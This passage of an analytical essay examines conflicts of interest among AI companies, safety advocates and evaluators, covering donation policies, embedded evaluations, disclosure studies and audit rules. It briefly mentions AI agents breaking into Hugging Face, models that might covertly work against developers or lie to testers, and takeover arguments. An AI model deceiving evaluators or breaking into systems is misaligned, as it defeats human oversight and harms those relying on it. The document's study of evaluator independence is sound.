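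Daniel Kokotajlo took a similar risk when he quit OpenAI in 2024. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. These cases show that some people will risk a lot of money to speak out, but not how common this is, because employees who stay quiet until their shares vest are unlikely to say so publicly.

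### What Anthropic employees say about their shares

In an online discussion that began in late 2025, an Anthropic employee said that their shares in the company explained only a "tiny tiny fraction" of their bias. They thought their friends, their secure and prestigious job, and the pull of being an insider mattered much more. In their view, even choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects people's thinking about AI at least ten times as much as equity does. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half their shares to charity. They also said that when they argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost the company money, they didn't notice the value of their shares influencing them.

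The employee's observations are poor evidence, because the buyers' agents in the valuation experiment described earlier greatly underestimated how much their role had biased them. Someone in the discussion made a similar objection, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe them.

The point about friends and status is better. Experiments have found that people lean towards the side they work for even when they are paid a fixed fee, so the job itself may cause much of the bias that critics attribute to shares. But this hardly clears the builders, since Anthropic provides their colleagues and prestige as well as their equity. If the employee is right, paying Anthropic's staff entirely in cash would leave most of the bias in place.

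The employee also pointed out that giving shares away doesn't end a person's interest in their value. Other Anthropic staff plan to give to similar causes, and together they own far more shares. Someone who cared about those causes would want the company to prosper even if they owned no shares themselves.

Another participant, who had just left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, took the conflict more seriously. They wrote that deciding in favour of safety could cost staff a lot of money, especially the company's leaders, who have the most shares and influence. They planned to accept their own shares for now and reconsider later. They wanted to donate some of the money, but also mentioned security, family and the freedom to choose future work. They put the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at more than 10%.

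Some participants argued that owning shares makes a warning more believable, because the person giving it could lose money. One of them thought this would work only inside a company, where everyone knows what is good for the share price. Outsiders often assume that talk of extinction is good for business, so they may hear a shareholder's warning as an advertisement.

### Do the conflicts cancel out?

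Few people say outright that the two conflicts cancel out. Johnston comes close in his study of the backlash against safety groups, writing that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". That is a fair reply to an investor who complains about other people's funding, but it doesn't mean an outsider can ignore both conflicts.

Two biases cancel only if they are about equally strong and push in opposite directions on the same question. Builders' and advocates' biases sometimes push in the same direction. Suppose Anthropic decides that a new model is safe to release, and a nonprofit whose main donors own Anthropic shares reviews the decision. The company's staff and the nonprofit's donors would both profit from the release. If the nonprofit agrees, its review will make the decision look better supported but do little to correct the company's bias.

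Anthropic's business depends on the view that AI is dangerous but that careful people should keep building it. This view also suits technical safety researchers, who need a danger to work on and models to study. Far fewer people earn a living from the view that all frontier development should stop. So when a careful builder and a technical safety researcher agree that development should continue, their agreement is weaker evidence against a halt than it looks, though this doesn't make a halt a good idea.

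### Are builders worse because of their money and control?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, calls the builders' conflict extreme. AI companies pay nearly all of their staff, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe, largely in shares. Those shares would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models, so the staff responsible for warning that a model is dangerous could lose huge sums by doing so.

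Power makes a conflict of interest worse. A participant in the discussion among Anthropic employees argued that society tries to keep people with extreme conflicts of interest out of powerful positions because even honourable people rationalise when the facts are unclear. The participant added that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival depends on one particular decision.

Owning shares gives builders some reason to be careful. A company whose model helped cause a disaster would lose customers and face lawsuits, and its share price would fall. But shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares. A disaster that did ten times as much damage as the company was worth would cost them no more money than one that just bankrupted it. They might die in a large enough catastrophe, but so would people who never had a chance to share in the profits.

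Surveys suggest that working in industry has little effect on what researchers think about AI risk in general. Karanam, of University College London, notes that in the survey where only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry, the proportion was similar in academia and industry. Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

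This is good evidence against the theory that companies invented the danger to sell their products, but weaker evidence that lab equity is harmless. Most researchers in industry own far less than $10 million in shares, and someone's answer to a general question about AI doesn't show how they would judge their own employer's next model.

The argument from control is stronger than the argument from money. An advocate who misjudges the danger may publish a bad report, which others can criticise, or help pass a bad law, which politicians can repeal. A builder who misjudges it can release a model before anyone outside has seen the evidence. Needless caution also does harm, and some of it is hard to see because nobody can identify the patients an earlier medicine would have saved. But delay usually leaves time to reconsider, which a release may not.

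### Are advocates worse because their forecasts are hard to refute?

The main arguments for thinking the advocates' conflict is worse are that nothing could refute their fears and that their employers pay them to be afraid. Andreessen made both in a 2023 essay, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) develops the first much further. It responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose, and that a sufficiently powerful system would kill everyone while pursuing them.

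Barnett and colleagues argue that if this is a theory about how training works, it should also predict something about the models people use now. Most of those models behave well most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is little evidence of a model's goals, because companies trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. They argue that bringing cookies is consistent with many motives, but that without a specific sign of malice there is no reason to suspect poisoning.

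The comparison is good only if models resemble colleagues in the relevant way. Developers adjust a model until it produces the behaviour they want, but nobody adjusted the colleague's brain to produce cookies. Still, Barnett and colleagues are surely right that a theory no behaviour could count against would be a poor guide to policy.

Some defenders of the pessimists reply that the problem applies equally to both sides, since events that both theories predict can't show which one is right. Barnett and colleagues expect people to notice problems in weaker AI systems and fix them before stronger ones arrive. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eight months after the essay appeared, a pessimist could cite the break-in as an example of goals nobody intended, and an optimist could cite it as a problem found early enough to fix. This doesn't make all theories equal, because a theory that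 rules out more outcomes is easier to prove wrong and so deserves more credit if its predictions hold.

When a claim is hard to refute, an existing bias lasts longer, but that is different from having a stake in the claim. Builders have the same problem. Anyone who buys Anthropic shares is also betting on a forecast about future AI, although the stock market will probably test that bet sooner.

The argument about employment is right about some organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US would have little left to do if AI turned out to be safe, while Google would still have its advertising business. The argument is less convincing about the organisations' staff. Foundation for Freedom Online complains that some AI safety experts are "regulatory migrants" who used to work on countering disinformation. If so, they have already changed fields once and could presumably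 do so again. The complaint is better evidence for a different suspicion, that some people will always find something that needs overseeing.

Barnett and colleagues founded the start-up Mechanize, so they would lose money if governments acted on the warnings they criticise. Readers can judge the cookie argument without knowing that. Their essay supports extra caution only when advocates claim that the danger is large enough to justify their own organisations.

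### Are the two sides really one community?

Matthew Petti doubts that there are two sides. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (Reason, September 2026), he writes that many frontier researchers and "doomers" share an almost religious belief that superintelligence will soon replace humanity. He quotes the philosopher Émile Torres, who calls their debate a "narcissism of small differences".

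The two groups overlap. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The new Anthropic employee who put the risk above 10% had come from the field's main funder. Much of the future funding for safety work may also depend on how much OpenAI and Anthropic are worth.

The overlap extends to bodies meant to be independent. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) found that a UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing.

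People can share most of their assumptions and still disagree about whether anyone should build the technology, which is the part of the debate that affects everybody else. Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, yet one resigned and the other stayed. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's president have funded opposing political networks. Someone who treated them all as one interest group would fail to predict much of what they do.

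Petti's description also doesn't fit many of the people involved. Andreessen and Yann LeCun reject the danger altogether. LeCun, who now runs a $3 billion AI company, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio both began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Alexander cites them as experts with no tie to a major AI company, though Hinton had only just left Google then.

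Petti and Torres do give outsiders a reason to be careful about judging a claim by how many people support it. When Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning, the public didn't get two independent opinions, because the men had worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments. Sorting people into builders and advocates can hide this, since a builder and an advocate who agree may have learned their views from the same few people.

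### Why comparing the conflicts can't settle who is right

Even if the two conflicts were exactly equal, one side's claims could still be more likely to be true than the other's, and the truth need not lie halfway between them. For example, smoking would cause cancer even if a cigarette company and an anti-smoking charity both depended entirely on what the public believes about smoking.

The less conflicted side can also be wrong. A vaccine manufacturer may have billions of dollars at stake when it says its vaccine doesn't cause autism, and a parent may earn nothing by campaigning against it, but the manufacturer is right.

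Yudkowsky and Soares use similar reasoning against people who dismiss warnings about AI as marketing. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that chief executives' motives have no bearing on how smart machines would behave, and they urge readers to study the technology instead.

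That is good advice about a theory, which anyone can read and argue with, but it is harder to follow when a company announces that its new model has passed its safety tests. Outsiders often can't see the full results or repeat the tests, so they need to know what the company stands to gain to decide how far to trust it.

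## Which rules could keep evaluators and advocates independent?

Rules on donations and shareholdings can remove much of an evaluator's financial stake in an AI company, but they do little about the evaluator's dependence on the company for access. At the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still choose which outsiders examine their unreleased models, what those outsiders see and, within limits, what they publish. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the company would probably help more, judging by an experiment with pollution audits in India. Campaigners don't need access, so the useful rules for them are mostly about whose money they take and whether they disclose it.

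### Does disclosure work?

Disclosure, which means publishing who pays whom, is the cheapest remedy. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants briefly saw a jar of coins from a distance, then estimated its value with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more for high estimates suggested about $20 when participants didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when they did. Participants who knew discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but the advice was $4 higher, so their guesses were still higher than those of participants who didn't know.

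Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or because they feel that disclosing a conflict frees them from the duty to be fair. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, reports evidence for both explanations. People again discounted the advice too little, but they did better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side.

Disclosure rules seem to work better when people can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose a conflict often chose not to have one. Similarly, a safety group might refuse a donation from an Anthropic engineer if it had to publish the gift. If the group discloses a gift it accepted long ago, readers still have to guess how much it matters.

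### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known disclosure failure in AI testing involved Epoch AI. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI could also see most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known that OpenAI was involved.

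Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch and later a co-founder of Mechanize, said that the contract barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back as a check. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That model differed from the one in the announcement, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But readers in December 2024 had no way to know that they should ask about any of this.

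Epoch AI still does paid work for AI companies, but it now publishes a list of clients with the year and purpose of each job, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. A list like this would have addressed the secrecy over FrontierMath, but not OpenAI's access to the answers. Epoch also says it doesn't lobby or take positions on AI policy.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of a technical fix for the access problem. According to three Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" in the pilot. A company that never sees the prompts can't train a model to answer them, so nobody has to rely on its promise not to.

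### Refusing company money, or charging for the work

METR has one of the strictest donation policies in the field. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. "At the direction of" also covers grants that an employee recommends from a donor-advised fund. The ban is broader than the policy METR described in March, which didn't cover every employee.

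The policy has two gaps. First, METR uses large amounts of free tokens, the units companies use to measure and sell the use of their models. If a company stopped supplying them, METR could buy tokens for public models but couldn't buy access to unreleased ones. Second, the ban doesn't apply to investors such as Jaan Tallinn, whose Survival and Flourishing Fund supports METR.

Refusing this money also makes hiring harder. Barnes, who founded METR, has written that it needs people who understand how frontier models are trained, and must compete with the companies to employ them. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR's website lists 25 technical staff. If METR paid each of them $1 million a year, roughly what frontier companies pay most researchers, the $71 million would cover their salaries for less than three years.

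Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, instead generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo wants evaluation to resemble auditing in established industries. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

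Apollo's rules prevent a company from paying more for a good report, which is the crudest abuse, but they can't stop it from hiring someone else next time. A fixed price also doesn't guarantee a neutral opinion, since the agents in the valuation experiment described earlier leaned towards their clients even on a flat fee. METR's approach isn't obviously better for every group. An evaluator that won't charge has to rely on donors, and many of the richest potential donors in AI safety hold lab equity.

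Other groups, including the Center for AI Safety, had published no policy on donations from lab employees as of March. The center's campaign against Anthropic suggests that a group can stay critical without a published policy. Still, publishing one lets outsiders notice when a group breaks or quietly changes it.

### Recusal and selling shares

Apollo requires anyone with a financial interest in a company to recuse themselves, or stand aside, from evaluations of that company. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

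Recusal works well for shares because few evaluators own them, but it works badly for friendships, which are common in such a small field. Suppose 12 of METR's 25 technical staff have a close friend or former colleague at Anthropic, and 12 have one at OpenAI. If these are different people, METR could assign each group to evaluate the other company. If they are the same people, as is likely in San Francisco, only 13 are left to evaluate both companies, and they may be the ones who know least about how the companies work. A sensible compromise would strictly require evaluators to recuse themselves when a partner, relative or recent colleague works at the company, and to disclose other relationships.

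A cooling-off period temporarily bars people from moving between an evaluator and a company it has evaluated, so that the hope of a future job is less likely to influence their work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes such periods in its protocols, along with conflict disclosures. This rule also makes recruitment harder, because a young researcher may refuse to join an evaluator if the job rules out a much better-paid one for the year after they leave.

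Donors can end a financial conflict more completely by selling their shares. A foundation that sold $7 billion of Anthropic stock and bought a broad mix of investments could fund safety groups for decades, whatever happened to Anthropic. Ideally, it should set the timetable for selling in advance, so that nobody can accuse it of waiting for good news. Moving shares into a charity, as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did, is a weaker remedy, because the charity still gains if the shares rise. A blind trust, in which a manager makes the investment decisions without telling the owner, does little to reduce the conflict until the manager sells, because the owner knows which shares went into it.

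Some donors can't easily sell their shares. Most of Anthropic's staff must wait for the lockup to end, and the OpenAI Foundation would give up much of its influence over OpenAI if it sold its stake. These donors could instead sell what they can and give a group several years' budget at once, with no right to take it back. The group could then criticise the donor's company without putting next year's salaries at risk, at least until the money began to run out.

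### METR inside Anthropic

Until recently, evaluators usually tested a model from outside or reviewed documents the company chose to show them. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let some evaluators work inside. In October 2026, six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic provides their workspace and equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR pays its own staff from donations. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to redact some sensitive information.

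METR's earlier terms were worse. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. This speaks well of Anthropic, but it is limited evidence about vetoes in general, because the public would probably never see a review that a company had blocked.

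METR received extensive private data for a later review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

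Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A rule about equity isn't enough, because Anthropic's staff could become major donors to evaluators, as Holden Karnofsky has remarked. METR's ban on donations from employees addresses most of this problem, but METR could change its own rule. Anthropic could address the problem itself by requiring every evaluator to refuse gifts from its current staff and to disclose any from former staff and investors.

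Anthropic is also using the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture helps other companies adopt Claude, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. It is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's goodwill, which a small nonprofit might not be, though size offers little protection. Enron provided less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did.

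### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that are narrower than he promised. The table compares three of these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Who pays | What the company can hold back |
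|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's assessment of risks from its models | METR's donors; Anthropic provides workspace and equipment | Some sensitive information |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR's donors | Confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Apollo normally charges a market price | Confidential information, and unconfirmed statements by staff |
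| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | Confidential information, and all results on internal-only models |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before they become public. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit, but a delay with no fixed limit would be much closer to a veto. Security researchers commonly give software companies 90 days before disclosing a flaw.

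Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results from internal-only models. If it found that an unreleased model lied to its testers, it could tell OpenAI but not the public, even though OpenAI's staff might already be relying on that model.

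The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. The committee is some protection against executives who want to suppress a report, but it isn't disinterested, because the foundation's charitable budget depends almost entirely on OpenAI's value. Transluce also hopes for broader access in early 2027, but the terms aren't settled. OpenAI will therefore probably see the first report before it agrees to the second project, which could put pressure on Transluce's staff even if nobody threatens them.

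Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to Apollo, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal. This right is useful, but readers would learn only that something was missing.

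Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But a company that might be for sale has a reason to stay on good terms with a likely buyer, even if it holds no shares in that buyer and takes no donations.

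Critics told NPR that the access was too narrow (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would deter most whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

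Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, so either could decline to renew them, much as Gyges had warned in METR's case. OpenAI's pilots are also short, so it could drop an awkward evaluator by letting its pilot end. A public promise makes backing out more embarrassing, but OpenAI still offered less than the employee-like access Altman had promised.

### What the law and the White House require

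Starting in January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission compliance audits from independent third parties and publish summaries, MINT Research reports. These developers will no longer be able to end outside auditing altogether when they dislike the results. But they will still commission the audits, so an auditor who wants repeat work has a reason to please them. Compliance auditors also check whether a company followed its rules, so a company with weak rules could pass.

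American accounting rules show how detailed an independence requirement may need to be. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required the lead partner on each account to step down after five years, and put a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, in charge of hiring the auditor. Similar rules for AI would, for example, stop a firm from auditing Anthropic while advising it on safety. Rotating lead auditors would be harder because so few people can audit AI systems.

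Federal commitments are looser. In September AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord's effect depends largely on who counts as an auditor. OpenAI says its November pilots fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, although he thinks the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, so a requirement to hire a paid auditor would favour evaluators that do.

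### Pooled money, levies and public institutes

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors. Factories there had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 factories. One group of factories hired auditors as usual. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers recheck some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

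Auditors under the old system often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was above it. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the rechecks. Judging whether an AI company's safety argument is convincing also takes more interpretation than remeasuring a chimney's emissions. Still, evaluators could rerun many tests on the same model, and the incentives in Gujarat were much like those the Illinois law will create.

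A similar system for AI could charge every frontier developer a levy and let a public body assign the evaluators. A levy of 0.1% would raise $50 million a year from a company with $50 billion in revenue. Evaluators would then have a small collective interest in the industry's growth, since their income would rise with it. The US board that oversees company auditors avoids this by setting its budget first, then dividing the cost among listed companies and brokers. The bigger obstacle is that only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier models, so the public body would have few to choose from at random.

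Pooled donations are a milder version that needs no law. METR gets some of its money through pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. Pooling makes it harder for any one donor to punish a group, because the fund's managers choose the grants. It helps much less if the donors have the same stake, since a fund with 100 donors who all own Anthropic shares would depend on Anthropic's share price as much as any one of them does.

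Governments can pay for evaluation without holding lab equity. METR receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But public institutes that do their own testing struggle to keep the staff they need. The UK institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and the general US federal pay scale stops at around $200,000, both far below what frontier companies pay. People who leave often go to organisations the institutes deal with. Paul Christiano, for example, headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute before joining the board of OpenAI's foundation.

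Higher pay would help, and so would secondments from universities, which let a researcher return to a secure job that no AI company controls. Neither would make governments neutral, because they want investment and a lead over their rivals, and a new administration can change an institute's budget or purpose. Government money is also a poor source of funding for campaigners, who often need to criticise the government. Many small donors are probably safer for them than one large one, although a group that relies on small donors has more reason to frighten the public.

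## How should an observer weigh claims from people with a stake?

Knowing that someone would profit from a conclusion doesn't refute their argument for it. An observer who can check the argument should do so. Motives matter when the observer has to take someone's word. It then helps to ask how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. By that standard, a warning that costs a builder money counts for much more than an advocate's warning, unless talk of danger also helps sell AI.

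### When motives are relevant

Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. Suppose an investor in OpenAI argues that strict American rules would drive AI development abroad. The investor would profit from lighter rules, but that doesn't affect where developers would go. In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis mocked a common version of this mistake, which he named Bulverism. Someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains how the opponent came to be wrong. People on both sides of the AI dispute do this when they attribute an opponent's alarm to grants, or calm to shares, before showing that the opponent is mistaken.

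Textbooks usually treat any appeal to a speaker's self-interest as irrelevant, as the philosopher David Hitchcock describes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*. A Scientific American article on the philosopher Douglas Walton's work gives the usual reason, which is that we should ask whether a doctor's advice is medically sound, not what the doctor is like. Walton thought some kinds of conversation were exceptions. A lawyer may reasonably tell a jury that a witness is biased, because the jurors did not see what happened and have to decide whether to believe the witness. The same remark would be out of place among scientists who can all examine the data. *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments* (Bondy, 2015) also defends many such attacks, arguing that facts about a speaker can be evidence.

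A claimant's stake matters more when outsiders can't easily check the claim, as two OpenAI announcements from September 2026 show. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", and two days later revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI had a great deal to gain from both announcements. But a computer can check a proof line by line, so the company's motives have no bearing on whether the proof is correct. Outsiders can't check in the same way whether the "intern" does an intern's work, so it makes sense to ask what OpenAI gains if people believe it does.

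Motives also matter when a speaker has chosen what to show, as drug companies did with the trials that Oostrom studied. A reader may find no error in a company's safety report or a campaign group's list of AI failures and still not know which questions the company or group chose not to study.

An accusation can also affect people more than it should. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone who has read that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" may still doubt its measurements after learning that it takes no money from AI companies. One precaution is to read a report before looking up who paid for it.

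### How much should a warning change an estimate?

When an observer does have to rely on someone's word, they can use the likelihood ratio from probability theory to measure how strongly that word supports a claim. The ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers in the following example are invented.

An observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high. Out of 1,000 imagined worlds, then, the risk is high in 100 and low in 900. An advocate would warn the public 95% of the time if the risk were high and 80% of the time if it were low, which means warnings in 95 of the high-risk worlds and 720 of the low-risk ones. Only 95 of those 815 warnings come from high-risk worlds, so hearing the warning should raise the observer's estimate from 10% to about 12%.

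A builder with valuable shares has a reason to keep quiet, and would warn 50% of the time if the risk were high and 10% if it were low. That makes 50 warnings in high-risk worlds and 90 in low-risk ones, so the estimate rises to about 36%. But perhaps warnings are also good marketing, and the builder would give one 40% of the time even if the risk were low. There would then be 360 warnings in low-risk worlds instead of 90, so the estimate would rise only to about 12%, as it did for the advocate.

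| Speaker | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 12% | 3% |
| Builder | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% | 6% |
| Builder whose warnings are also marketing | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% | 8% |

The advocate in this example may be sincere, but the warning is weak evidence because the advocate would probably have given it anyway. For the same reason, the estimate would fall to 3% if the advocate declined to warn, but only to 6% if a builder declined.

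The charge that warnings are hype matters a lot, since it makes the difference between 36% and 12%. It can be partly tested by comparing a company's warnings with its lobbying. A New York legislator complained to Axios of technology companies "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. A company that warns about AI and then lobbies against the rules its warning would justify looks more like an advertiser than one that lobbies for those rules, although a critic might see the latter as regulatory capture.

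The answer also depends on the observer's starting probability. Someone who began at 1% would reach only 5% after the builder's more informative warning, while someone who began at 50% would reach 83%. Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same warning, agree about the speaker's motives and still reach very different estimates. Expert surveys don't settle which starting probability to use, because their typical answers differ so much.

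Nobody has measured how often an Anthropic founder would warn about AI if it were safe. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability can hide this. In its example, one side of a die certainly has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. An observer who can't tell whether a builder's warnings are marketing can likewise say that the warning raises the estimate to somewhere between 12% and 36%, which is more honest than giving a single figure.

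### Ten warnings from one funder

If ten advocates like the one in the example reached their views independently, the observer could multiply their likelihood ratios. Ten warnings at 1.19 each would give a combined ratio of about 5.6, raising the estimate from 10% to 38%. This is slightly more than one warning from the quieter builder would raise it.

Now suppose that all ten get their money from the same foundation and simply repeat its view. After the first warning, the observer already knows what the other nine will say, and the estimate stays at 12%. Real groups fall between these cases. Ten nonprofits funded by Coefficient employ different people who study different things, so their combined warnings are stronger evidence than one warning but weaker than ten independent ones.

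How the funder chose the groups also matters. In a field with thousands of researchers, a foundation that wanted to support ten alarmed groups could find them whether the risk was high or low. Their ten warnings would then be no evidence about the risk, even if everyone was honest and had thought carefully. It would be more useful to know how many people had studied the question and what fraction of them ended up worried. The same applies to ten investors in one AI company who all say that fears are overblown.

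### What a sacrifice can show

Testimony against interest is a statement that harms the speaker in some way if people believe it. The builder's warning in the example is strong evidence for that reason. In real cases, the harm is mainly evidence that the speaker is sincere, and a sincere speaker can still be wrong.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. A researcher then gives up so much money that the observer becomes certain the researcher believes the danger is severe. If people with this researcher's background would come to believe that 60% of the time when the risk is high and 30% of the time when it is low, the observer's estimate should rise to about 18%. A larger sacrifice would not raise it further, because the observer is already certain the researcher is sincere.

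### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI for about two years when he refused to sign its exit agreement. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI's exit documents also provided for cancelling shares that employees had already earned.

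TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at about $2 million. In a forum discussion started by simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that it would probably have been at least "85% of my family’s net worth", and clarified that the total included the shares. If both figures are right, he expected to be left with roughly $350,000.

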